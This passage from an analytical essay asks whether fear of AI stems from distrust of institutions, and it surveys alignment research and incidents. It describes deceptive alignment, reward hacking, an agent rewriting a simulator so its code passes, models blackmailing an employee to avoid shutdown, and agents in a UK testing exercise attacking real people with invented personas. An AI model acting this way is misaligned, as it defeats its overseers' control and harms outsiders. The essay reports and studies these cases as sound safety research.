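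Khatchadourian calls Bostrom's fears evolutionary in their simplest form, since Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which a cleverer species has brought close to extinction. Samuel Butler also started from biology. The Cold War had some influence too. Bostrom's institute in Oxford named one room after Stanislav Petrov and another after Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who talked his captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. The people who chose those names had clearly thought about armies, but they had learned that a catastrophe can come close even when nobody wants one, which seems relevant to AI.

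Omohundro's case is the best support for the causal premise. He came from physics and computer science, and Singularity Weblog's *Steve Omohundro* lists among his work two programming languages, Mathematica's 3D graphics and a system that learned to read lips. In March 2008 he told a meeting of transhumanists about a conference in Memphis three weeks earlier, where about 130 scientists had met to discuss building general-purpose AI. A speaker there asked who would still proceed at full speed if AI was highly likely to cause human extinction. Omohundro expected no hands to go up, but half the audience raised theirs. He then showed the transhumanists a slide about Nazism, Maoism, Stalinism and the Rwandan genocide, as examples of what happens when people put ideas ahead of human beings.

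The political horrors of the twentieth century did shape how he saw the danger, but he used them to judge the researchers, not to predict how machines would behave. He had given an interview on self-improving AI in October 2007, so the show of hands cannot have started his interest. He makes his argument about machines in *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008). There he starts with systems that have harmless goals and argues that they will still tend to improve themselves and to behave like the rational agents of economic theory unless their designers counteract these tendencies.

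Economists developed that theory to describe buyers and firms. Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, even proposed that rival machines would make themselves too complicated for each other to follow, a stand-off he named "Mutually Assured Distraction" after the nuclear doctrine. A critic could fairly ask whether a theory of markets and superpowers fits machines. Answering that requires comparing the theory with how machines behave, because its history cannot settle the question.

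### What surveys could add

Most people who worry about AI have probably never read any of these three, but their fears could still come from concern about institutions. Researchers could ask the same people how much they trust companies and governments and how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI. No one seems to have published this comparison from a 2025 or 2026 survey. Konstantinou cites recent Pew Research Center polling, which found that American adults have grown more concerned about AI since 2021 and are more likely than experts to say they are more concerned than excited. But general concern about AI includes lost jobs, surveillance and much else, so the polling reveals little about fear of losing control.

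Even a strong correlation between distrust of companies and fear of AI would be ambiguous. People who distrust companies might fear machines in place of their employers, as the critics suggest. Or they might reason that companies they don't trust will build machines carelessly, which is a sensible inference and leads to the root-cause claim. Pollsters could distinguish the two by also asking about an AI system made by a developer the respondent trusts. People who made the inference should worry less about that system. People whose fear is displaced should probably worry about as much as before, because they don't recognize what they are really afraid of.

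### Too many real objects

Without such evidence, critics have had to guess what the fear is really about, and they disagree. Malik sees a distrust of ordinary voters beneath the worry about AI, much like the one he finds in Wells. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, suggests that people have lost faith in democratic societies' ability to manage themselves, after events such as 9/11 and the 2008 financial crisis, and that they still have nuclear war in mind. The economist Robin Hanson thinks most fear of AI is fear of the future, because people dislike the thought of descendants with alien values. The psychologist Steven Pinker has said that dystopian AI scenarios project the psychology of the dominant male onto intelligence.

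Choi and Babcock, in *American Paranoia*, compare the AI of news stories to the "amoral superman", the historian Richard Hofstadter's phrase for the all-powerful enemy imagined in paranoid politics. They pasted articles from Fox News and The New York Times into ChatGPT, asked what each writer was afraid of, and then asked for the recurring keywords, which included surveillance, democracy and control. But their question presupposed a fear, so ChatGPT would very likely have named one for an article about gardening too, and they made no comparison with articles on other subjects. Choi and Babcock concede, quoting the critic Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, that paranoid people can perceive true things.

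These accounts cannot all have found the one thing that people are really afraid of. Malik describes people who want to take power away from the public, whereas Chiang describes a public that wants protection from companies. A government of experts would reassure Wells but alarm many of the people CSIS describes, who have already seen experts fail. Literary critics had the same difficulty with Frankenstein's monster, who could stand for a proletariat, an abandoned baby or the unconscious. Different people may have different hidden fears, and one person may have several, but then it is misleading to say that fear of AI is "really" fear of capitalism or of any other single thing.

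A critic could answer that it doesn't matter which account is right, because if every one of them describes an off-track process and one of them must be true, the fear is off track anyway. This works only if the list of accounts is complete, and it leaves out the ordinary possibility that somebody heard an argument about machines and found it convincing. The list also includes the experience of living under the threat of nuclear war, which might teach people something. CSIS itself calls nuclear war a real existential threat, so anyone who learned from that experience that technology can endanger humanity learned something true.

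The CSIS commentary also makes the mistake that C. S. Lewis named "Bulverism" in the 1940s, which is to assume that someone is wrong, without first showing it, and then explain how they came to be wrong. The commentary says outright that the warnings about AI are wrong and that the question is why people make them.

The commentary also lists past predictions of disaster that failed, such as famine and overpopulation. This is a legitimate argument, because a poor record of similar warnings is a reason to start with a low probability. But one of its examples, a pundit's 2019 warning that a coming pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, was close to right. Covid-19 began that same year. The commentary counts 7 million deaths, while the World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

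Konstantinou handles the matter better because he also says where he thinks the reasoning fails. Like Chiang, he believes the fear has a source in Silicon Valley. He thinks Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have modelled their imagined AI on a rapacious billionaire there. But he also answers their argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. He objects that seeking some power is different from seeking as much as possible. His wish to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make crossing slightly easier. This objection is equally strong wherever their fear came from. Konstantinou is more afraid that AI will faithfully serve a few executives and generals, but he still thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares.

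### Where disbelief comes from

People who dismiss the danger can be biased too. Khatchadourian observed in 2015 that those who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Some had an obvious financial interest, and others may have liked their work too much to think ill of it. Yudkowsky describes having had this bias when he was younger, when he demanded a flawless argument from anyone who disagreed with him but held his own position to a lower standard.

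Selection can produce the same effect without any dishonesty. Kahane reports a similar point by the philosopher Tim Mulgan about the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever pleasant experiences they like. Most philosophers think it refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Mulgan noted that many undergraduates are unconvinced, and that few of those who are unconvinced become philosophers. Similarly, students who think AI might kill everyone have a reason to avoid building it, and students who find the idea ridiculous are unlikely to join a safety institute. People in both fields will then find that most of their colleagues agree with them. This sorting seems to be incomplete, because half of the Memphis audience would have gone ahead even if extinction was likely.

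The same arithmetic applies to dismissals of the danger. If people who earn their living from AI would dismiss the danger 80% of the time whether or not it was real, their dismissal leaves the estimate at 10%. Explaining away either the fear or the disbelief therefore only returns the estimate to its starting point, and both sides still need evidence about machines.

The starting estimate also has an origin. Kahane points out that reasons eventually run out and people fall back on intuition, and that debunking is most effective there because nothing else supports the belief. Forecasts of extinction involve a good deal of intuition. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5%, and no experiment has produced a figure like that. It is reasonable to ask what in his temperament or surroundings makes him so sure, and equally reasonable to ask what explains the certainty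 in the CSIS commentary, which calls the danger nonsense with no basis in fact.

Origins also matter when someone relies on another person's word. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, starts from the fact that most of our beliefs come from other people. Someone who fears AI only because Yudkowsky does should want to know about his earlier confident mistakes. If they are calm only because an AI executive is, they should want to know about the executive's financial stake in AI. A reader who has checked the steps of the argument for the danger depends much less on either person.

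## How misalignment can arise when nobody means harm

The argument that AI could become dangerous by itself has only a few steps, and anyone can check them without knowing who proposed them. Some are theorems, some rest on experiments with small programs, and some were close to conjecture when first proposed. The critics' case depends a good deal on whether any of these steps requires someone to behave badly. If every route to a misaligned system began with a company cutting corners, fear of such systems would be fear of companies. One way to test this is to imagine a well-funded public hospital that has no shareholders, rivals or deadline and is developing an AI system to plan its patients' treatment.

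### Scores that are slightly wrong

Nobody can measure good care directly, so the hospital has to train its system on a proxy objective, perhaps the scores that a panel of doctors gives to each plan. Doctors are sometimes tired or mistaken, so a plan can get a high score because it is good or because the doctors overrated it. We can write this as U = V + e, where U is the score, V is the plan's true value and e is the error.

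Suppose that V and e are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. True value and error then contribute equally to a high score on average, so a plan that scores u has an expected true value of u/2. If the system compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score, these are the average results:

| Plans compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
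|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Comparing more plans still helps the patients, since the best-scoring plan out of a million is about three times as good as the best-scoring plan out of ten. But the error in the score grows just as fast, and anyone who trusted the score would expect twice the benefit that patients get.

The outcome is much worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1 in x², so that one plan in a hundred has an error above 10 and one in a million has an error above 1,000. Among a million plans, the largest error will typically be around 1,000, and the next largest will usually be hundreds lower. The true values all lie within about 5 of the average, so they hardly affect which plan the system picks. It picks the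 plan with the largest error, whose expected true value is about 0, the same as a randomly chosen plan's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this for a common way of training chatbots. Developers train a second model to predict which outputs people will prefer, and use its predictions as the score. Because the score is imperfect, they also penalise the chatbot for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the error in the score is independent of true value and has a light tail, like the bell curve, relaxing this penalty lets true value grow without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, a chatbot can earn an enormous average score while being no more useful than before. It behaves as it did originally, except that it occasionally produces an output with a huge undeserved score, too rarely to incur much of a penalty. The paper's title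 refers to Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The scoring models of the time looked fairly safe in this respect. Kwa and colleagues ran tens of thousands of texts through two of them, and the scores mostly followed light-tailed distributions. But the researchers thought the independence assumption probably fails in practice. Earlier experiments had found that a system's outputs get worse if developers push it too hard towards a learned score, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent.

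Nobody in this argument is greedy, hostile or careless. The doctors mark honestly, and the hospital chooses the plan with the best marks.

### Goals that leave something out

A score can also be wrong because it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a machine whose goal includes only some of the things its designer values, in a world where all of those things compete for limited resources. They proved that if the machine settles into a final state, it will have reduced everything its goal omits to the lowest possible level. Otherwise, it could still give up a little of something the goal omits to get more of something the goal includes.

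Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 units each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. An algorithm told to maximise only revenue and engagement may do good at first, since the total reaches 20 if all four amounts become 5. But the algorithm will keep reducing diversity and well-being to increase revenue and engagement. If no amount can go below zero, it ends with about 7 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. The total is then about 14, which is lower than at the start.

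Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the users and designers eventually lose out whichever two goods the algorithm maximises. The harm therefore doesn't depend on greed, though a critic could read it that way because one of the chosen goals is advertising revenue. A charity that chose diversity and community well-being would run out of money and bore its users. The loss has no limit if the omitted goods can fall far enough and no amount of the others can make up for them. The argument requires only limited resources, an incomplete goal and a machine that keeps maximising it.

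Researchers who study organisations worked out much of this for people. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, as universities do when they hope for good teaching but promote people for publishing research. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A large bonus for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others, so a flat wage may work better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the designer and the machine as another case of this principal–agent problem, in which someone relies on an agent with different aims.

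A sales team on commission, a school judged by its test results and a neural network in training are all under strong pressure to improve a measure that omits part of what people want, so the same mathematics applies to all three. This explains the likeness between companies and AI better than Ted Chiang's theory of projection does. The debunking claim therefore fails for this part of the fear, because someone who learned to distrust targets in a sales office is right to distrust them in AI too.

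Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the argument to systems much more capable than people. They concede that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless, and that designers can usually correct an objective once they see what went wrong. They worry about fixed objectives that judge only outcomes. Outcome-based objectives are useful because people can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

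In one example, an electricity company asks a coding agent to reduce the number of power cuts and to keep passing safety simulations. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company now has fewer power cuts but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The danger comes from the agent's competence, because nobody would accept code from an agent that acted at random.

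Marklund and colleagues also estimate how much designers would have to specify to make such an objective safe. Describing one safe outcome in full might take terabytes of data. Because that outcome may be unattainable, the designers would also need to describe fallbacks, perhaps millions or billions of them. The proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of others, or at least of those outside its own cluster of similar outcomes. This is a strong assumption, since a system that learns that patients hate one kind of needless pain can guess that they will hate many others. The result is therefore more convincing as a warning about fixed objectives than as a forecast.

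They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". Even if designers convey very little about what they want, a system can do better than an untrained one if the designers limit how hard it optimises by the right amount. This limit closely resembles Holmström and Milgrom's flat wage.

### The right score and the wrong goal

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is specified correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in every training level it lay at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored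 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it used them for something its trainers had not intended. During training, getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward, and running to the right was apparently easier to learn. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Training had not shown it whether the colour or the shape mattered, and it usually went to the gem.

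A third agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests and had become an end in itself. In the 1970s, Langdon Winner described much the same thing in large organisations, but this agent had no experience of bureaucracy that could explain its behaviour.

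These agents are primitive by the standards of 2026, and researchers soon found ways to improve them. Langosco and colleagues found that the problem shrank greatly if the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022), researchers repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), another group reported that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference suggests that the standard agent was mostly running into coins on its way. The group then tried a training method that let the agent keep learning in the new levels without further rewards, and this agent did turn back for the coin.

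In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that many of these examples depend on very simple systems, and that wrong goals become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations. A language model trained on text about almost everything can explain why it would be silly to hoard keys and ignore chests.

The coin experiments partly support him, since a little variety helped a lot. But the original agents had already trained on a huge variety of levels, which differed in almost everything except the coin's position. Variety helps only if it separates the intended goal from other goals that fit the training data, and trainers may not know what those other goals are. In the hospital's records, for example, patients who recovered may also be the ones who went home early. A system trained on them could learn to aim for early discharge,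 and nobody would notice until an epidemic filled the wards with people who needed to stay. Missing this would not make the hospital unusually careless, because no one can list all the coincidences in a large body of data.

### Goals inside a trained system

The CoinRun agent ran to the right, but that doesn't show that it contained anything like a plan. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what would happen if training produced a system that does plan. They call something an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but the optimiser was the person who designed it, not the cap. Most trained networks may be more like bottle caps, but a network could learn to search, because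 searching is a good way to solve many problems.

Such a system would have an objective that no programmer wrote. The programmers choose the score that training uses, and training keeps whatever internal objective produces good scores. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may learn to search for doors or for red things. If it learns to search for red things and later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it could plan capably to reach the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish outer alignment, which means choosing a score that matches what people want, from inner alignment, which means getting the system's own objective to match the score.

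Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up caring about other things, and some decide not to have children. Evolution has no motives, so a process without bad intentions has produced agents whose goals differ from what it selected for. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, and offer it mainly to show that such a mismatch is possible.

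Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment. A system might understand the training objective but pursue it only as a means to some other end, and so behave well for as long as good behaviour was useful. This does not require resentment or ambition. A system that plans towards any lasting goal, and can predict that bad scores will lead its trainers to change that goal, has a reason to get good scores. The description can still sound like a story about a treacherous servant, and Hubinger and colleagues show some awareness of that risk. They replaced the term "optimization daemons", which earlier writers had used, partly because it made the systems sound too human.

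In 2019 this was mostly theory, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood. Researchers have since looked for such behaviour in experiments on large models. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's objection that language models are not optimisers is less of a refutation than it seems, because Hubinger and colleagues agree that an optimising process need not produce an optimiser, as in their bottle cap example. The two sides disagree about what training produces, and so far neither position depends on whether the trainers are good people.

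### Why almost any goal could be a reason to stay on

A wrong goal would matter less if people could always switch the system off. Two ideas associated with Nick Bostrom suggest that this may be difficult. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic connection. A brilliant chemist may make medicines or poisons, and becoming better at chemistry does not determine which. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different agents are likely to pursue survival, resources and information, because these are useful for a very wide range of goals. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument earlier. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

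A small example shows how this could happen without any instinct for survival. Suppose a machine can either let people shut it down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose among outcomes B, C and D. Nobody knows its preferences, so every ranking of the four outcomes is equally likely. A comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, and B, C or D comes first in the other 18, so the machine prefers to stay on three times in four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would prefer to stay on 99 times in 100.

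*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a much more general result of this kind. It concerns an agent that moves between states of a simple world and earns rewards according to the states it visits. Suppose one choice leaves open everything that another does, up to a relabelling of the states, and more. The wider choice is then optimal for at least as many goals, because swapping the rewards of a few states turns each goal that favours the narrower choice into a matching goal that favours the wider one. In Pac-Man, most goals definable over the game's states make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen. Most of these goals have nothing to do with the usual score.

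Turner and colleagues wrote partly to answer people who thought the worry came from imagining machines as humans. They conclude that the tendency to seek power arises "not from anthropomorphism" but from symmetries in the environment. This is a direct reply to the charge of projection that Chiang and Steven Pinker made. The machine in the example avoids shutdown because shutdown removes most of the outcomes on its list, not because it enjoys dominating anyone.

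### What the theorems leave out

The result depends on how one counts outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine only counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose Dreamland. In the example with four outcomes, suppose that shutdown leads to nine outcomes that differ only in which sheep the machine counts. Nine of the twelve possible favourites then follow shutdown, so the machine prefers shutdown in three quarters of cases. Thorstad agrees with the objection that no sensible machine would care which sheep it counted, but points out that this objection relies on assumptions about what machines care about rather than on counting.

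A trained system is also not a random draw from all possible goals, because designers usually try to specify a good reward, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Thorstad makes the point more forcefully. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he isn't lucky to have that preference just because the reverse is mathematically possible. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her would multiply the number of possible wicked preferences without making him any more likely to have one.

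Both objections are right, and they limit what the theorem shows about real systems. They weaken Russell's simpler point about coffee less, because a system can benefit from staying on whether or not its goal is random. The hospital's planner can do more if it is running, whether its goal is good care or early discharge. Something else in its training would have to outweigh this advantage, such as a strong preference for letting people switch it off. Developers can try to instil that preference, but they would have to use the same training methods, and a flawed score or a misleading coincidence could again lead the system to learn something slightly different.

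An agent also will not necessarily seize power just because it would benefit from it. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often merge: that power would help agents with many different goals, that such agents will probably seek it, and that they will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, but the theorems establish at most a version of the first. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument depends on a system that puts far too little value on human control, or that wants something else enough to sacrifice it.

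J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, has also argued that such theorems show little without further assumptions about machines' goals. As Thorstad reports, Gallow agrees that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but doubts that disempowering humans would help it do so, because a world where fewer people can act has, in some ways, fewer options. Gallow also thinks it is easy to define power in a way that makes its usefulness trivially true. If power means being able to achieve one's aims without giving anything up, everyone has a use for it.

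Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence. He defines power as the range of outcomes and probabilities an agent can bring about, regardless of its goals. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the wider position. If the wider position extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it.

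But Tarsney also proves that many positions have no such ranking. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, because the second leaves a one-in-six chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which raises its chance of success from a third to a half. No ranking of the two positions by power would predict both choices.

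Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts most about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with complete control. It predicts much less in a world like ours, where there are many powerful parties and anyone who tries to dominate stands to lose a lot. He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he is unsure how hard alignment will be. His conclusions seem about as strong as the mathematics supports. The mathematics explains why a capable system with a wrong goal might resist correction, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such systems.

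### Whether an intelligent machine would know better

The orthogonality thesis is the standard answer to Chiang's objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have the insight to abandon a harmful goal. Thorstad's version of the objection is better because it concerns how developers build current systems, not intelligence in general. Russell imagined a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it has more patients to experiment on. Thorstad told GPT-4o, already far from the best model at the time, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans. The model's answer was no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. A system trained on human writing learns a great deal about what people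 mean and value, so its designers do not need to spell out every exception, contrary to what Norbert Wiener assumed in 1960.

This change makes the crudest stories about literal-minded machines much less plausible, and it weakens the claim that designers would need to specify billions of outcomes one by one. But a model's answer to a question mainly shows what it knows. Later training can reward the model for passing tests or finishing tasks, and so strengthen behaviour that it would condemn if asked about it. People don't always act on what they know about morality either. Thorstad may be right that the knowledge will usually guide the behaviour, but his conversation with GPT-4o cannot show this, because the model had no chance to infect anyone.

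### Where people come in

People do have a role in the full argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out in six premises, listed by Thorstad. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents. There will be strong incentives to build them. Building aligned ones will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people. They will gain so much power that humanity loses control entirely. This will be an existential catastrophe.

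The premise about incentives and the part about what looks attractive to deploy are both about people. A company seeking profits or an army seeking an advantage would satisfy them, but so would the hospital. Its patients will die without better treatment, which gives it an incentive as strong as anyone's that nobody would call greed.

The hospital would still have choices. It could regularly review and correct the system's goal, which avoids the worst losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. It could limit how hard the system optimises, as Marklund and colleagues suggest, and accept that some patients will miss out on a better treatment. It could also keep testing for another year. Each of these precautions has a drawback, and a developer with a rival close behind would find them harder to accept. But the hospital could take them all and still make the wrong decision, because a system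 that has learned to aim for early discharge will look just like one that has learned to aim for good care as long as the patients who recover are the ones who go home early.

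## What tests and incidents with AI systems show

Only experiments can show how often training produces a system that does something nobody wanted. The agents that ran past a coin in 2021 had been trained only on a video game. Much of the later evidence comes from language models, which are trained on a large part of what people have written. This makes the later results more relevant to the systems people worry about, but also much harder to interpret.

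### From insecure code to general misconduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took language models whose developers had already trained them to behave well, and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general requests. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese programming model.

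Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational, so the security holes alone cannot explain the change. A likely explanation is that the models learned from the examples what kind of assistant they were supposed to be. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program is careless or malicious, but writing the same code for a lesson is helpful.

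Although nobody asked for the toxic answers, the researchers chose the bad examples, which a sensible developer would leave out. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studies a more realistic case. The trouble there begins with reward hacking, so nobody has to write a malicious example. A test that a model can pass by cheating may be enough, and careful people write such tests too, because every proxy objective leaves something out. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as a demonstration that the same effect can appear in realistic post-training.

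Neither result shows a system with a plan. A model that turns nasty on every subject is fairly easy to notice, and it looks more like the incoherent machine that Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi expect than like one that patiently deceives people. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a fault trained into one area of a model's behavior will stay in that area.

### The blackmail test

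In June 2025 Anthropic published a more dramatic set of tests, *Agentic Misalignment*. In one scenario, an AI system handles email for a fictional organisation and is given a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails reveal that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the system, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits these tests and quotes some of what the models wrote.

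One model wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail and was "an ethical gray area", but that being decommissioned would permanently end its ability to serve American interests. This is the same reasoning as in Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, and the model showed no sign of hatred or love of power. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 22% of the time on average across three such scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

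A month after Anthropic published the tests, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and enchanted people by signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had similar hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, until he documented every session, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without noticing. In Nim's most famous sentence, which had sixteen signs, he asked for an orange over and over. Once Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

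Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning they pursue misaligned goals covertly and strategically. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe models in words meant for human minds. One paper uses the word "pretending" 137 times. The blackmail test's designers acknowledged in supplementary material that their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being dangerous.

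They also propose a useful comparison for tests in which a model seems to resist shutdown. Researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as much as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, then "resisting shutdown" overstates what is really poor handling of contradictory instructions.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team has lent some support to the charge of staging. This person told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the company had wanted a vivid example to show policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

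A staged test can still be worth running. Engineers drive cars into walls built for the purpose to learn what happens in a crash, though this doesn't show how often cars crash. Likewise, the blackmail test doesn't show how often an AI office assistant will blackmail anyone. Unlike a car, however, a language model may well behave differently because the test scenario reads like a thriller.

Summerfield and colleagues say they are not dismissing the danger, and their standards are most useful for sorting the evidence. They accept the finding that OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess against a strong program, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. The same study counted some unexpected moves as hacks, though a model that makes one may just be playing badly. Betley's experiment does well by these standards, since it compared insecure code with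 secure code and with insecure code in a harmless context.

### An exercise that reached real people

Summerfield and his co-authors were writing from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A year later, in late July 2026, AISI had an unstaged incident during a routine exercise to measure how well AI agents can hack. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts, and in 10 of these an agent acted on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer caught and rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

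Most runs went as AISI intended. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

AISI wanted to know whether the agents could solve the exercise. It had left internet access on so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse to see what the models could do at their best. It never told an agent to deceive anybody, but it had not told them to leave outsiders alone either, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. No person involved wanted to hurt the maintainer. Anthropic called the behaviour concerning and the actions unsanctioned. Because the user and the developer both objected, this is a much clearer case of misalignment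 than the Bing chatbot's conversation with Kevin Roose.

The institution's mistakes contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the bounds of the exercise, and AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But in some runs, an agent went out of bounds even though its instructions were enough to solve the exercise properly. In its first statement, which appears in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a conversation about how to evaluate such agents safely. In its October assessment, it examined the model's own conduct.

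In August AISI could not tell how far the model had believed that everything it met was part of the exercise, which would be the obvious defence of its behaviour. In October Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported on experiments in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent problems in models from other developers.

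The system's statements about who would get hurt seem to have had little influence on its actions. That is worrying enough without supposing that the system had a guilty conscience and was looking for an excuse, the sort of reading Summerfield warns against. GPT-4o gave David Thorstad the right answer about curing cancer, but only in conversation, whereas Mythos 5 had opportunities to attack. It often gave the right answer when asked and attacked anyway.

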